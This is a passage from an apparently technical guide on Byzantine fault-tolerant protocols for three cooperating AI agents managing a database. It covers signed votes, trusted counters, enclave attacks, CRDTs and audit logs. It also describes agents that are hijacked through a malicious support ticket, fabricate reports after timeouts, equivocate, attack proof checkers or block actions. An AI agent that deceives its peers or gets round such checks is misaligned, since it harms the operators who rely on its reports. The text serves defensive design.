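Their protocol, XPaxos, normally uses only t + 1 nodes to process requests. With three nodes, A and B might sign and store every request while C stands by and receives copies. If A or B fails or loses contact, another pair takes over. In tests across Amazon data centres around the world, XPaxos was almost as fast as a version of Paxos, which tolerates only crashes.

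The table compares these protocols for three nodes.

| What goes wrong | Dolev–Strong and basic Sync HotStuff | Sync HotStuff variant for slow nodes | XPaxos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One liar, all messages on time | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| No liar, one node cut off | May split | Safe | Safe |
| No liar, all three cut off from one another | May split | No guarantee | Safe, but nobody can decide |
| One liar and one honest node cut off | May split | May split | May split |

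The Dolev–Strong protocol can fail even when all three agents are honest, because an agent that receives no order by the deadline acts as if none was sent. If C loses its connection before A's order arrives, C follows the default and holds while A and B migrate. An XPaxos node that is cut off waits, because it cannot gather the signatures it needs. PBFT with four nodes remains safe in every situation in the table, though it may have to stop until the network recovers.

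XPaxos's guarantees seem to suit the database better, since an outage among honest agents is probably more common than an agent sending false messages on a perfect network. But Liu and colleagues assume that accidental Byzantine faults are largely independent of network faults, which may not hold for AI agents. A network problem can both delay messages and make a tool time out, and Kaynar and colleagues found that a timeout sometimes leads an agent to fabricate its report. This combination is most dangerous if the model writes the protocol's messages itself, because it could then also send its peers conflicting messages.

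### A deadline for the harness

Lamport and colleagues give a formula for the deadlines. A node must wait for a message with k signatures until

T₀ + k(μ + τ)

where T₀ is the time at which the commander starts, μ is the longest time a node needs to produce and deliver a message, and τ is the largest difference between two honest nodes' clocks.

Because μ includes the time to produce a message, the deadlines must be much later if a model takes part. Suppose the harnesses need at most ten seconds to sign and deliver a message, and their clocks differ by at most one second. If A starts at 12:00:00, an order with one signature must arrive by 12:00:11 and an order with two by 12:00:22. If each message also had to wait for a model call of up to 20 minutes, the second deadline would be 12:40:22. An honest agent whose model took 21 minutes would still miss it and count as faulty.

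The models should therefore give their verdicts before the protocol starts. At the agreed time, each harness signs its model's stored verdict, or "hold" if there is none, and from then on it forwards messages without consulting the model. A slow model may prevent a migration, but it cannot make the nodes reach different decisions. Liu and colleagues assume that processing time on a correct machine is negligible compared with network delay. That is reasonable for a harness that only checks and forwards signatures, but not for a language model.

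A long time limit is practical when decisions are rare. A company that migrates its database twice a year can let each round last ten minutes, which would have prevented the split at 12:02. The same limit could be unacceptable for a service that makes decisions all day.

However, no limit is completely safe. Roughgarden considers ten seconds plausible for the Internet under normal conditions, but calls the assumption unreasonable for anyone worried about outages or deliberate attacks on the network. Giridharan and colleagues note that delays are more predictable within a data centre than between data centres. Placing all three harnesses in one building therefore makes late messages less likely, but it also means that one power failure can stop all three.

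The harnesses also need reliable clocks. The Dolev–Strong protocol requires them to agree on when each round starts and ends, so they must correct their clocks regularly, and a faulty agent must not be able to mislead the others about the time. Sync HotStuff only requires the clocks to run at the same speed, because its nodes measure waiting times and do not have to start each step together.

### Who distributes the keys

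Signed protocols assume that someone has given every agent the others' correct public keys in advance, but Roughgarden notes that the protocols do not specify how. In the database example, each harness can create a key pair, keep the secret key and give H the public key. H checks that each key came from the right harness and installs the same list of three public keys in every harness. If A and B received different keys for C, a message from C could be valid for A and invalid for B, and forwarding it would not resolve the disagreement.

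Lenzen and colleagues worked out how many liars a group can tolerate when only some nodes have registered keys. By their formula, three nodes can reach consensus despite one liar only if all three are registered. If one node, the commander, is just sending an order to the other two, its lieutenants, only the commander needs a key. This fits a remark by Lamport and colleagues that with one traitor, the lieutenants need not sign their messages, provided that each can tell who sent a message.

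The secret keys must also stay separate. If all three harnesses run under one account on one server, an attacker who takes over C may be able to read A's key and sign orders in A's name. The impossibility result for unsigned messages then applies again. H should replace any key that may have leaked, but only between decisions, so that all the agents use the same list during a vote.

### What a hijacked agent can still sign

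A hijacked agent has its own secret key, so its false statements carry valid signatures. The harm it can do depends on whether the attacker controls only the model's verdict or also what gets signed. Suppose a malicious support ticket misleads C's model into reporting that the backup is complete when it is missing. If the model can only pass a verdict to the harness, the harness signs one statement and sends the same copy to A and B, so C casts a bad vote but cannot equivocate. If the model can run commands that read the key or call the signing program directly, the attacker can make C sign "migrate" for A and "hold" for B. The harness should therefore keep the key where the model's tools cannot reach it.

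If C signs two conflicting statements, the signatures prove that it equivocated, and A and B can suspend it without asking anyone else. A single false statement is harder to deal with, because a signature does not show whether the statement is true. It also does not show whether C was hijacked or had read a truncated log.

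## Can a small trusted component replace the trusted person?

A small trusted component can take over one of the human oracle's duties, ensuring that A and B receive the same statement from C. A trusted component is a piece of hardware or software that the agents assume works correctly even when the node around it doesn't. If each of three agents has one, the group can agree on the order of requests even if one of them lies, and late messages never cause honest agents to settle on different orders. But the component can't judge whether a statement is true, so it can't replace a person who restores the backup to see what is in it.

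### Why three nodes become enough

In a system of three nodes, two quorums of two may have only the lying node in common. If something prevents that node from voting for different actions in the two quorums, one shared node is enough, as it is when faulty nodes can only crash. Tolerating f faulty nodes then requires 2f + 1 nodes instead of 3f + 1.

This works only if the nodes can also prove to one another who said what. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) shows that, without deadlines for message delivery, preventing equivocation alone still requires n > 3f. Adding digital signatures makes it possible to convert a protocol that tolerates crashes into one that tolerates lying nodes, with no additional nodes. Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither non-equivocation nor transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) explains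 the same theorem. Signatures alone don't stop C from signing two conflicting votes. If C is prevented from equivocating but messages are unsigned, it can still tell everyone the same false story about what A said, and B cannot check it while A's own message is delayed.

All three agents need the trusted component. Gunn, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* that trusted components cannot raise the number of faults a group survives unless more than two thirds of the nodes have one. Two out of three is exactly two thirds, so giving the component to only two agents is not enough.

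### A counter that signs

The simplest such component is a trusted counter. Veronese, Correia and colleagues describe one in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, along with MinBFT, a protocol that uses it. The counter stores a number and a secret key. When the harness gives it a message, it raises the number by one and signs the message and number together. It never signs without raising the number, so no two messages from one agent can carry the same number.

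Earlier designs put more into the component. A2M (2007) keeps a whole log inside it, and the node can add entries to the log but never change them. TrInc (2009) relies mainly on counters, so its component has much less to store.

MinBFT resembles PBFT but has one fewer round. Suppose A leads, the last number B and C accepted from A was 6, and a release program sends all three agents a signed request to migrate.

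1. *Prepare.* A's counter signs "migrate" with the number 7, and A sends the result to B and C.
2. *Commit.* B checks the signatures, checks that A is the current leader, and checks that it has already accepted A's number 6. B's own counter then signs a commit message, which includes A's proposal, and B sends it to the others. C does the same.
3. *Accept.* An agent carries out the request once it has commit messages from two agents, counting its own.
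4. *Reply.* The release program accepts the result after two matching replies.

Now suppose that A lies and wants B to migrate while C holds. Its counter cannot sign both requests with 7, so A gets "migrate" signed as 7 and sends it only to B, then gets "hold" signed as 8 and sends it only to C. B accepts 7 and includes A's signed proposal in its commit message. C cannot process 8 because it has not seen 7. When B's message arrives, C finds the proposal for 7 inside it and backs "migrate" too. By the time both agents reach "hold" as number 8, the question is already settled. If congestion delays B's message for an hour, C may stay undecided for that long, but it does not hold in the meantime. Under the Dolev–Strong protocol, a delay of ten seconds was enough to make the agents reach different decisions.

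A can also skip a number. Suppose A gets a meaningless message signed as 7, keeps it to itself, and sends "migrate" to both B and C as 8. Neither will process a message that follows a gap. Their timers run out, both ask for a new leader, and two requests are enough to replace A. This delays the group. Without the rule against gaps, A could have sent "migrate" as 7 to B and "hold" as 8 to C, and each would have treated its message as the next request.

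The rule also protects a change of leader. In a three-node version of PBFT, a new leader, B, could hide its earlier vote for "migrate" from C. In MinBFT, B's counter gave that vote a number, say 12, and to become leader B must report every message its counter has signed since the last checkpoint, a state that at least two agents have confirmed. C rejects the report if it skips from 11 to 13. If the report includes 12, C learns about "migrate" and will not accept a plan that leaves it out. MinBFT therefore needs timely messages only for liveness.

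Bessani and colleagues point out that MinBFT detects equivocation but doesn't prevent it. Its counter will sign contradictory statements under different numbers, and the other agents find the contradiction by reading every message in order. In Hybster, a later protocol, the component labels each statement with its place in the protocol and refuses to sign a second one with the same label. An agent can then rely on a single message without having seen the earlier ones, but the component is more complicated than MinBFT's.

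### A dispute about the price

In *Dissecting BFT Consensus*, Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues (2023) argued that protocols like MinBFT need fewer nodes but have three weaknesses that outweigh this benefit: clients may never get an answer, the nodes must process requests one at a time, and an attacker may be able to reset the counters. Bessani and colleagues, several of whom had designed such protocols, replied to each point.

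With three agents, the client can be left without an answer as follows. A is a dishonest leader that sends "migrate" to B but not to C, and B's messages to C are late. B has two commit messages, A's and its own, so it migrates and replies to the client. A doesn't reply, so the client has only one of the two replies it needs. C times out and asks for a new leader, but B sees no reason to join the request and A refuses. C must also ignore B's messages from the old period when they finally arrive, because it has already asked for a change.

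Bessani and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they attribute it to how engineers usually build replicated systems. PBFT has a similar problem when it uses a shortcut for reading data. They propose that each node that accepts a request send the others the signed commit messages as proof, so that C can act on them too. Gupta and colleagues had considered this and expected it to slow the system significantly, especially in large groups. Bessani and colleagues calculate that it adds 2% to the number of messages when a group built to survive ten faults handles requests in batches of 500. For three agents that decide a few things a day, the overhead hardly matters.

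The second objection also concerns speed. A counter that has signed a message about request 8 cannot then sign one about request 7, so nodes cannot work on requests out of order. Bessani and colleagues reply that this limit comes from keeping the component tiny, and that Hybster avoids it by running several counters in parallel. Gupta and colleagues prefer to return to 3f + 1 nodes and use the leader's counter only to save time. In their tests with up to 97 nodes, this design handled up to 185% more requests than protocols with 2f + 1 nodes. However, it needs at least four nodes to tolerate one fault, so it does not help an operator who has only three agents.

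### When a counter returns to an old number

The third objection is that safety can fail if the counter can be rolled back. Suppose A's counter signs "migrate" as 7, A sends it to B, and B migrates. A then restores its counter from a copy saved before the vote, when the number was 6. The counter signs "hold" as 7, and A sends that to C while B's messages to C are still delayed. C can't tell that the counter has already signed another message as 7, so it accepts "hold" with A's support, and the database is corrupted.

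Gupta and colleagues had in mind enclaves, where many designs put the counter. An enclave is an area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, is not supposed to be able to read or change. An enclave in SGX, Intel's version, can save its state to disk in encrypted form, which stops A from reading or editing the file but not from supplying an old one. Some hardware counters keep their value permanently and resist this attack, but they take tens of milliseconds per use and wear out after a limited number of writes.

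Bessani and colleagues answer that a counter need not save its state. In Hybster, the number and the key exist only in the enclave's memory. If A restarts the enclave, both are gone, and the other nodes treat A's counter as crashed. For a planned restart, an administrator can transfer the state by hand after checking that the new enclave is genuine. A power cut that stops two of the three counters would halt the group but not split it. Bessani and colleagues concede that many published systems largely did not address the matter, and that anyone who puts one into production must check that the component has the properties the protocol assumes.

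This check matters for AI agents because operators routinely copy, snapshot and restart the virtual machines in which agents run. If the counter is an ordinary program in the virtual machine, restoring a snapshot returns the counter to an earlier number, even if nobody intends an attack. Copying the machine produces two counters with the same key, and each can sign a different message with the number 7. The slow hardware counters are fast enough for agents, because a delay of tens of milliseconds is negligible next to a model call that takes seconds. A group that votes a few times a day will also use few writes.

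### Attacks on secure enclaves

Veronese and colleagues warned that a trusted component is a disadvantage where an attacker has physical access to the machine. Three attacks published in 2025 showed how cheap physical attacks have become. Battering RAM used a circuit board costing about 50 dollars, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to defeat the protections of both Intel's SGX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. WireTap recorded the encrypted traffic between processor and memory and recovered the secret key that an SGX machine uses to prove it is genuine. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to servers with newer DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such physical attacks.

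C's owner could run a fake counter on an ordinary computer and use a stolen proof-of-genuineness key to pass the check that A and B make before registering it. The fake could then sign both "migrate" and "hold" with the same number. An attacker who reads a real counter's signing key can also sign two conflicting messages with the same number.

The extent of the damage depends on the type of key. Veronese and colleagues offer two versions of their counter. In the faster one, every counter holds the secret keys of all the others so that it can check their messages. An attacker who opens C's counter could therefore also forge numbers for A and B. In the version with ordinary digital signatures, the attacker gets only C's key. A group of three should use the second version, because the group's protocol can tolerate a fault in C but not forged messages from all three agents.

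The attacks matter most when the agents' owners distrust each other. If one company runs all three agents in a well-guarded data centre, the counters still protect it against a malicious support ticket that takes over C's model, because the ticket doesn't give its sender physical access to the hardware. If three rival companies each host one agent, each has physical access to its own counter and possibly a reason to cheat. The counters may also share a flaw. Arun and Ravindran (2020) note in *DuoBFT* that few manufacturers offer suitable enclaves, while Byzantine protocols depend on nodes that don't all fail for the same reason.

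DuoBFT includes a fallback in case the counters fail, but it needs a fourth agent. A client can then accept a decision after two votes, which is safe only while the counters work, or wait for a third vote, which makes the decision safe even if the counters fail. With three agents, the equivalent safeguard is a unanimous vote.

### Out of the model's reach

In an AI agent, the counter belongs in the harness or, better, in hardware beneath it. The model should have no tool that can read the counter's key, reset its number or choose what it signs. A counter written as ordinary code in the harness protects the group if an attacker controls only the model's answers, but an attacker who controls the harness can edit the number. ABCperf's *MinBFT*, a publicly available implementation of the protocol, comes with a counter that runs outside any enclave, and the documentation says not to use that counter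 in untrusted environments.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment*, advise against large trusted components, since more code gives an attacker more to attack. Ideally, the component should be small enough for a formal proof that it is correct. Unlike a counter, a language model can't meet that standard, so putting a whole agent into an enclave would go against this advice. An enclave around the model could prove which model produced an answer, but the answer could still be wrong.

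The other harnesses must also refuse to act on any message that lacks a number. If A and B accept unnumbered votes from C through a chat channel, C can equivocate there and the counter won't prevent it. Discussion before the vote can stay unnumbered, because no agent acts on it.

Numbering or signing a statement doesn't make it true, and the counter can't force C to send anything. Of H's four duties, the counter takes over relaying messages and, together with the protocol, counting votes. Settling a dispute about facts still requires a person or program that can check them.

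### A channel that everyone hears

The agents can also avoid equivocation without a component in each node, by using a channel that delivers every message to all of them in the same form. For example, if C says "hold" on an open radio frequency, A and B both hear "hold". According to *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012), n > 2f nodes are enough with such a channel.

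*Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) gives the exact condition for consensus in networks where each message reaches all of the sender's neighbours identically and on time. Such a network can tolerate f liars if and only if every node has at least 2f neighbours and the network's connectivity is at least ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1. Connectivity of at least k means that the network has more than k nodes and stays connected if any k − 1 of them are removed.

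Three agents that can all hear one another form a triangle. For f = 1, the condition requires each node to have two neighbours and the graph to have a connectivity of ⌊1.5⌋ + 1 = 2. The triangle meets both requirements, because each agent has two neighbours and removing any one agent leaves the other two connected.

| For one liar (f = 1) | Private links need | Common channel needs | A triangle has |
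|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neighbours per node | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Connectivity | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The triangle only just meets the condition. Each agent announces its starting value once, and all follow the majority. If C announces two values, everyone counts the first, and if C says nothing by the deadline, everyone counts "hold". The agents don't need signatures, as long as each can tell which agent made each announcement.

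Overhearing also helps when agents are not all linked directly. In a ring, each node has only two neighbours, and with private links no ring can tolerate a liar. Khan and colleagues give the example of a five-node ring that can tolerate one liar when nodes overhear their neighbours. If a node changes a message before passing it on, the neighbour that sent the original hears the altered version and can report it.

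The deadline is still essential. *Asynchronous Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan and Vaidya, 2019) proves that without timing guarantees, even approximate agreement requires at least 3f + 1 nodes on a common channel. Suppose C has crashed, A starts with "hold" and B starts with "migrate". A and B must eventually decide without C. Say they decide to hold. Now suppose instead that C is honest but slow and also starts with "migrate", while A is a liar that behaves exactly like an honest agent that started with "hold". B receives the same messages as before, so it holds, even though both honest agents started with "migrate" and validity requires them to migrate. If A and B had decided to migrate in the first case, the same argument would apply with B as the liar and C starting with "hold".

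Signatures and trusted counters do not change this result, because A sends no conflicting messages and forges nothing. MinBFT is consistent with it because MinBFT guarantees only that honest agents carry out the same signed requests in the same order. It doesn't guarantee that a choice wins if both honest agents prefer it. An operator of three agents who also wants that guarantee needs a deadline for votes. H needed one when B's vote was late, and a machine in H's place would need one too.

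### Shared logs and blockchains

Agents that communicate over the Internet have no common radio frequency, but they can share an append-only log, a list that anyone in the group can add to and nobody can delete from. Each agent writes its signed vote to the log and ignores votes that arrive any other way. If C writes "migrate" and later "hold", A and B see both entries in the same order and count the first. They can apply H's rule that the first choice to get two votes wins. Since they read the same list, they reach the same result even if A reads it an hour after B.

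If the log also stamps each entry with its own clock, the agents can use those stamps instead of their own clocks to enforce the deadline. They can agree to ignore votes stamped after 12:10 and to hold if neither choice has two votes by then. An agent must wait until the log shows a stamp later than 12:10 before it concludes that no more valid votes will appear.

All of this moves the trust to whoever keeps the log. That party must show every reader the same entries, must not delete or reorder any, and must not selectively refuse an agent's entries. If the log is a table that one administrator can edit, the administrator is a trusted third party with the same power H has when relaying messages.

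| Shared record | Who or what the agents must trust | What goes wrong if the trust fails |
|---|---|---|
| Log service from one provider | The provider and anyone with its administrator password | Two agents may see different votes and split |
| Shared memory in a data centre | The memory servers, which may crash but must not lie | The same |
| Public blockchain | Enough of the computers that maintain it, and the server through which each agent reads it | A rewritten or falsely reported history can split the agents |

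Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues (2022) built the version with shared memory, which they call *uBFT*. Each node has a region of memory that only it can write and every node can read. The system needs 2f + 1 nodes and less than one megabyte of this memory, and it can complete a request in ten microseconds. The servers that hold this memory only store and return data, so they are much simpler to secure than the agents. However, they are additional machines, and the operator needs three of them to survive the crash of one.

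Many blockchains use Byzantine protocols internally, so a company that records its agents' votes on one relies on nodes run by strangers. If the agents all read the chain through the same commercial server and don't verify it themselves, that server can show A and B different histories, and the company again has to trust a single provider. The standards for such uses are still new, and *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 standards written specifically for AI agents on Ethereum, a large blockchain, had reached their final form.

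False data can still cause losses on a blockchain. Xia and colleagues cite Moonwell, a blockchain-based financial service that lost 1.78 million dollars because of a misconfigured data feed.

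## Which tasks can three agents share without consensus?

Three agents need trusted counters or shared logs only when the honest ones must all choose the same action from conflicting options, such as "migrate" and "hold". Much database work involves no such choice. If A, B and C each look for slow queries, they can search in different places and report different things without damaging anything. The one-third limit does not apply to such tasks, so an operator can sometimes protect three agents against a liar by changing the task instead of adding a fourth agent or a person.

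### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

Suppose agents A, B and C need a program that converts records from an old format to a new one without crashing. C writes one and B vouches for it, but A suspects that both are lying. A would lose a vote, but if C has to supply a formal proof that the program never crashes, A can run a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. If the proof fails, A rejects the program, whatever B and C say. If it passes, A can rely on the program not to crash, even if C is a liar. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same point about language models: an invented proof does no harm because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

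Until recently, proofs about ordinary software took experts years to write. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks and started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many inputs to see whether any crashes it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers restated what these tests check as exact properties of the compiled programs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq checked them. Each proof covers every input under 64 megabytes, not just those a fuzz test tries.

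Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help, as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, far too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community confirmed it in about a day. The reviewers ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. A should check C's proof the same way, since a dishonest agent may attack the checker instead of supplying a valid proof.

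Checking also lets agents divide up a large job. When Anthropic had Claude agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents worked in parallel and used a shared map of intermediate statements to decide what to prove next. Two agents that prove the same statement in different ways waste some effort but do not conflict.

A program can pass a check and still not do what its users want. A program that discards every record and then exits normally would pass C's test, because it never crashes. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that nobody should call software "formally verified" without saying which properties the proof covers. People must also trust the definitions, the checker and the model of the machine. The proofs for the 123 libraries, for example, assume a simulated processor and operating system, and they do not rule out other kinds of bug.

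Stating the right property can be much of the difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test on 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, each of which broke a rule its software was supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 looked for the bugs by writing informal correctness proofs. It found eight when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rules. The operator should therefore write the property for the converter, such as "every old record appears exactly once in the new tables, with all its values", because C would choose an easy one if it could. The Lean reviewers likewise certified both the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and its proof.

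If two different answers both pass a check, the agents still have to agree on which one to use. For example, A and B might each write a correct converter but store dates differently. Checks are also better at showing that something exists than that it doesn't. A customer's signed request to delete an account proves that the customer asked, even if two agents falsely deny it. But if C received the request and hides it, A has no signature to check and can't tell whether the customer asked.

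### Merging updates instead of ordering them

The agents can also keep a shared notebook about the database. Each has its own copy, adds notes such as "the 2 a.m. backup took nine minutes", and sends them to the others. If the notebook is just the set of all notes, copies that have received the same notes are equivalent, whatever order the notes arrived in. Computer scientists call a data structure with this property a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT).

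Most CRDTs assume that every node is honest. Many systems number each node's updates, and two nodes check for missing updates by comparing the highest numbers they have received. C can exploit this by sending "backup complete" to A and "backup missing" to B, both as its update number 1. A and B each have C's updates up to number 1, so they conclude that their copies match and never discover the difference.

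Kleppmann (2022), in *Making CRDTs Byzantine Fault Tolerant*, closes this gap in four steps.

1. *Naming.* The name of each update is a digest of its content. C's two notes have different content, so they have different names.
2. *Linking.* Each update lists the digests of the latest updates its author had seen.
3. *Comparing.* When A and B make contact, they exchange the digests of their newest updates, meaning those that no other update lists yet. If these match, the whole notebooks match, because each digest also covers the digests listed inside the update, and so on back to the first note. If they differ, A and B follow the links back and send each other whatever is missing.
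4. *Judging.* Some updates make sense only in context. An agent can delete a note, for instance, only if the note exists. The others judge such an update solely by the earlier updates it links to, directly or indirectly. Those are the same for everyone, so A and B reach the same verdict even if A has notes that B lacks.

Once A and B have compared copies, each has both of C's notes. This works with any number of Byzantine nodes, as long as the honest ones can reach each other without going through a Byzantine one. Kleppmann explains that the one-third limit applies to protocols that allow only one message from each sender under each number. Such a protocol has to choose between C's two notes, which takes a quorum of more than two thirds of the nodes. The notebook keeps both notes, so the agents need no quorum and the limit does not apply.

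If the agents accept every note, they never have to reject an update and can skip the fourth step. Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein (2021) had already shown that some CRDTs tolerate equivocation by any number of faulty nodes without detecting or preventing it. For more complicated data types, such as text that several nodes edit at once, Kleppmann conjectures that the four steps are enough and leaves the proofs to later work.

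A merged notebook can still contain false notes, and agent A can never tell whether another note is on its way. The notebook also has no fixed order, unlike a log that a trusted party keeps. The agents therefore can't use it to count votes on the migration. A might see two votes for "migrate" and act on them while B's copy still shows one.

Merging cannot protect some rules, such as a spending limit. Suppose the agents share a cloud budget of 100 dollars a day and record their spending in the notebook. A sees that nobody has spent anything and spends 60 dollars. Before A's note arrives, B also sees no spending and spends 60 dollars. Both agents were honest and stayed within the limit according to their own copies, but the merged notebook shows 120 dollars. The fourth step does not help, because B's update does not link to A's, so every agent judges it valid.

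Kleppmann and Heidi Howard worked out in 2020 which rules survive merging. According to jzhao.xyz's *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases*, a rule survives if merging copies that each satisfy it never breaks it. Nodes that merge data in this way can maintain exactly those rules despite Byzantine faults. The rule "no account falls below zero" survives if agents can only make deposits. If they can also withdraw money, it fails for the same reason as the spending limit.

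### Giving each agent its own part

The operator can enforce the limit by dividing it into separate accounts, one for each agent, with 33 dollars a day in each. The cloud provider refuses any spending beyond that, so no agent needs to know what the others have spent. If C is a liar, it can waste 33 dollars a day, and two liars can waste 66, but the daily total never exceeds 99. The drawback is that A cannot pay for a 60-dollar job even on a day when B and C spend nothing.

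Data can be divided in the same way. A alone may change the customer tables, B the order tables and C the activity records, and the database enforces this through separate credentials. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, describe a file system that enforces this kind of division even on an untrusted server. Each file belongs to a user or a group, and the other users' software accepts a change only if someone with permission to make it has signed it. An attacker who controls the server still can't pass off altered versions of A's files. If the attacker also steals C's key, only the files that C may write are at risk.

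The damage can spread when agents read one another's data. C can fill its activity records with false entries, and A may act on them. If C stops, no other agent can do its share of the work. Some jobs also require changes to more than one agent's tables. A new order might have to appear in B's tables and reduce the stock figure in A's at the same moment. If only one agent makes its change, the database is wrong.

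The migration in the running example needs consensus partly because all three agents write to the same tables. If each agent wrote only to its own tables and could read both layouts, A could migrate this week and C next month. Restructuring the database this way takes work, but the agents would have one less decision to make together.

### Catching a liar afterwards

For some tasks it is enough to find out later who lied. Suppose C manages 10 gigabytes of spare storage and promises to lend 8 to A and 5 to B. Each promise looks correct to the agent that receives it, and neither agent can see that C has promised 13 in total. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) introduces its system with a similar example, in which each node has 10 units of a resource to lend.

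Under PeerReview, every node keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Each entry has a digest that also covers the previous entry's digest, so a node that alters an old entry changes every digest after it. With each message, the sender includes its latest digest, signed, which commits it to everything in its log up to that point. The recipient answers with a signed digest of its own, so neither can later deny the exchange. Other nodes, called witnesses, audit each node. Here A and B are C's witnesses. They pool the digests C has signed and ask C for the log entries that connect those digests.

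No answer can now clear C. If it kept one log for A and another for B, no single log fits both signed digests, which proves that C cheated. If it hands over one log containing both promises, the witnesses run a correct copy of C's program on the recorded requests. That program would not have promised 5 gigabytes with only 2 left, so the log also proves that C cheated. If C stays silent, the others treat it as suspect and stop dealing with it until it replies. An honest node that was merely slow can clear itself by answering, and no evidence can prove an honest node faulty. An earlier paper, *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, points out that such evidence also resolves disputes in which two nodes accuse each other.

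PeerReview requires at least one honest node among each node and its witnesses, not an honest majority. If all three agents audit one another, A can therefore expose B and C even when both are lying. But A can detect a lie only if it affects A in some way. If C breaks a rule in a message to B, and B hides the message and treats A correctly, A won't find out. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults unimportant in practice because, as far as the honest nodes can tell, the liars are behaving correctly.

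With AI agents, the audit can cover the harness but not the model. PeerReview works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, which is not true of most language models. The log could record the model's verdict as an outside input, and the witnesses could then rerun the harness alone. They could prove that C's harness sent A an approval and B a rejection for the same script, but not that C's model was wrong to approve a bad one. Haeberlen and colleagues give a similar example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

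SUNDR detects another deception, in which a server shows users different versions of their shared files. In the simplest design, each user signs every operation together with the full history of earlier operations. Say A updates the shared instructions for emergencies, and the server hides the update from B. B then makes a change and signs a history that lacks A's update. A's history has the update but lacks B's change, so neither history continues the other.

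From then on, the server has to keep A and B apart. Each agent checks that any history it receives contains its own last operation. B's new history lacks A's update, so A will notice if the server shows it anything new from B. Li and colleagues call this guarantee fork consistency, and it is the strongest one possible without a trusted party online. A and B can expose the server by comparing their latest histories over any other channel. The operator could also add a small device that updates one file every five seconds. As long as A and B both see its updates, they know the server cannot have separated them for longer than that. The full system signs short summaries instead of complete histories. According to MIT's *6.5840 2024 Lecture 21* (2024), similar ideas appear in the version-control system Git and in blockchains.

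Both systems reveal a lie only after somebody may have acted on it. That is acceptable for the storage loans, where B loses an afternoon and the operator replaces C, but not for deleting data. Haeberlen and colleagues say that detection alone is not enough where a fault does irreversible harm, such as deleting every copy of a file or paying out cash from a machine.

### When nobody can undo the action

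After a successful migration, the company wants to delete the old tables permanently. The database can require signatures from A, B and C before deleting them. The default is "hold", so the tables stay unless all three sign. Two liars cannot force the deletion, because they lack the third signature, but one liar can block it. This is not consensus, since a dishonest C can stop an action that A and B both want.

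If an action requires signatures from k of n agents, k liars can force it and n − k + 1 can block it. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so requiring more signatures makes an action harder to force but easier to block.

| Signatures required from three agents | Liars who can force the deletion | Liars who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Honest mistakes have the same effect. When a deletion needs all three signatures, a bad one goes ahead only if every honest agent approves it by mistake, although one misleading document could fool all three. Mistakes more often block good deletions. If each agent independently rejects 5% of good deletions by mistake, at least one agent will object to about 14% of them. Old tables that should have been deleted then take up storage until the agents try again.

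The rule is safe because the database carries out the deletion once, in one place. If the agents acted separately, C could send its signature to B alone, and B would act before A. For the original migration, the operator should therefore let the database switch to the new layout when it has all three signatures, and refuse old-style records from then on.

The last agent to sign also decides when the action happens. A and B might sign on Monday, when the backup is intact, while C waits to sign until Friday, after the backup has failed. So each signature should name the exact action and expire soon, by the database's own clock. The database can also repeat any checks it can run, such as whether the backup still exists.

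Waiting for all three agents to sign can be riskier than acting at once. If somebody is using a stolen password to copy customer records, the theft continues while the agents wait. The operator could let any one agent suspend an account but require all three to restore it. A lying agent could then lock out honest users, which would inconvenience them but destroy nothing.

A liar who blocks every deletion is harder to deal with than one who equivocates. C's signed rejections show that it blocked the deletions, but rejecting a proposal breaks no rule, so an audit of the logs will find no violation. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. The operator has to judge whether C's objections are reasonable, and replace C if they are not.
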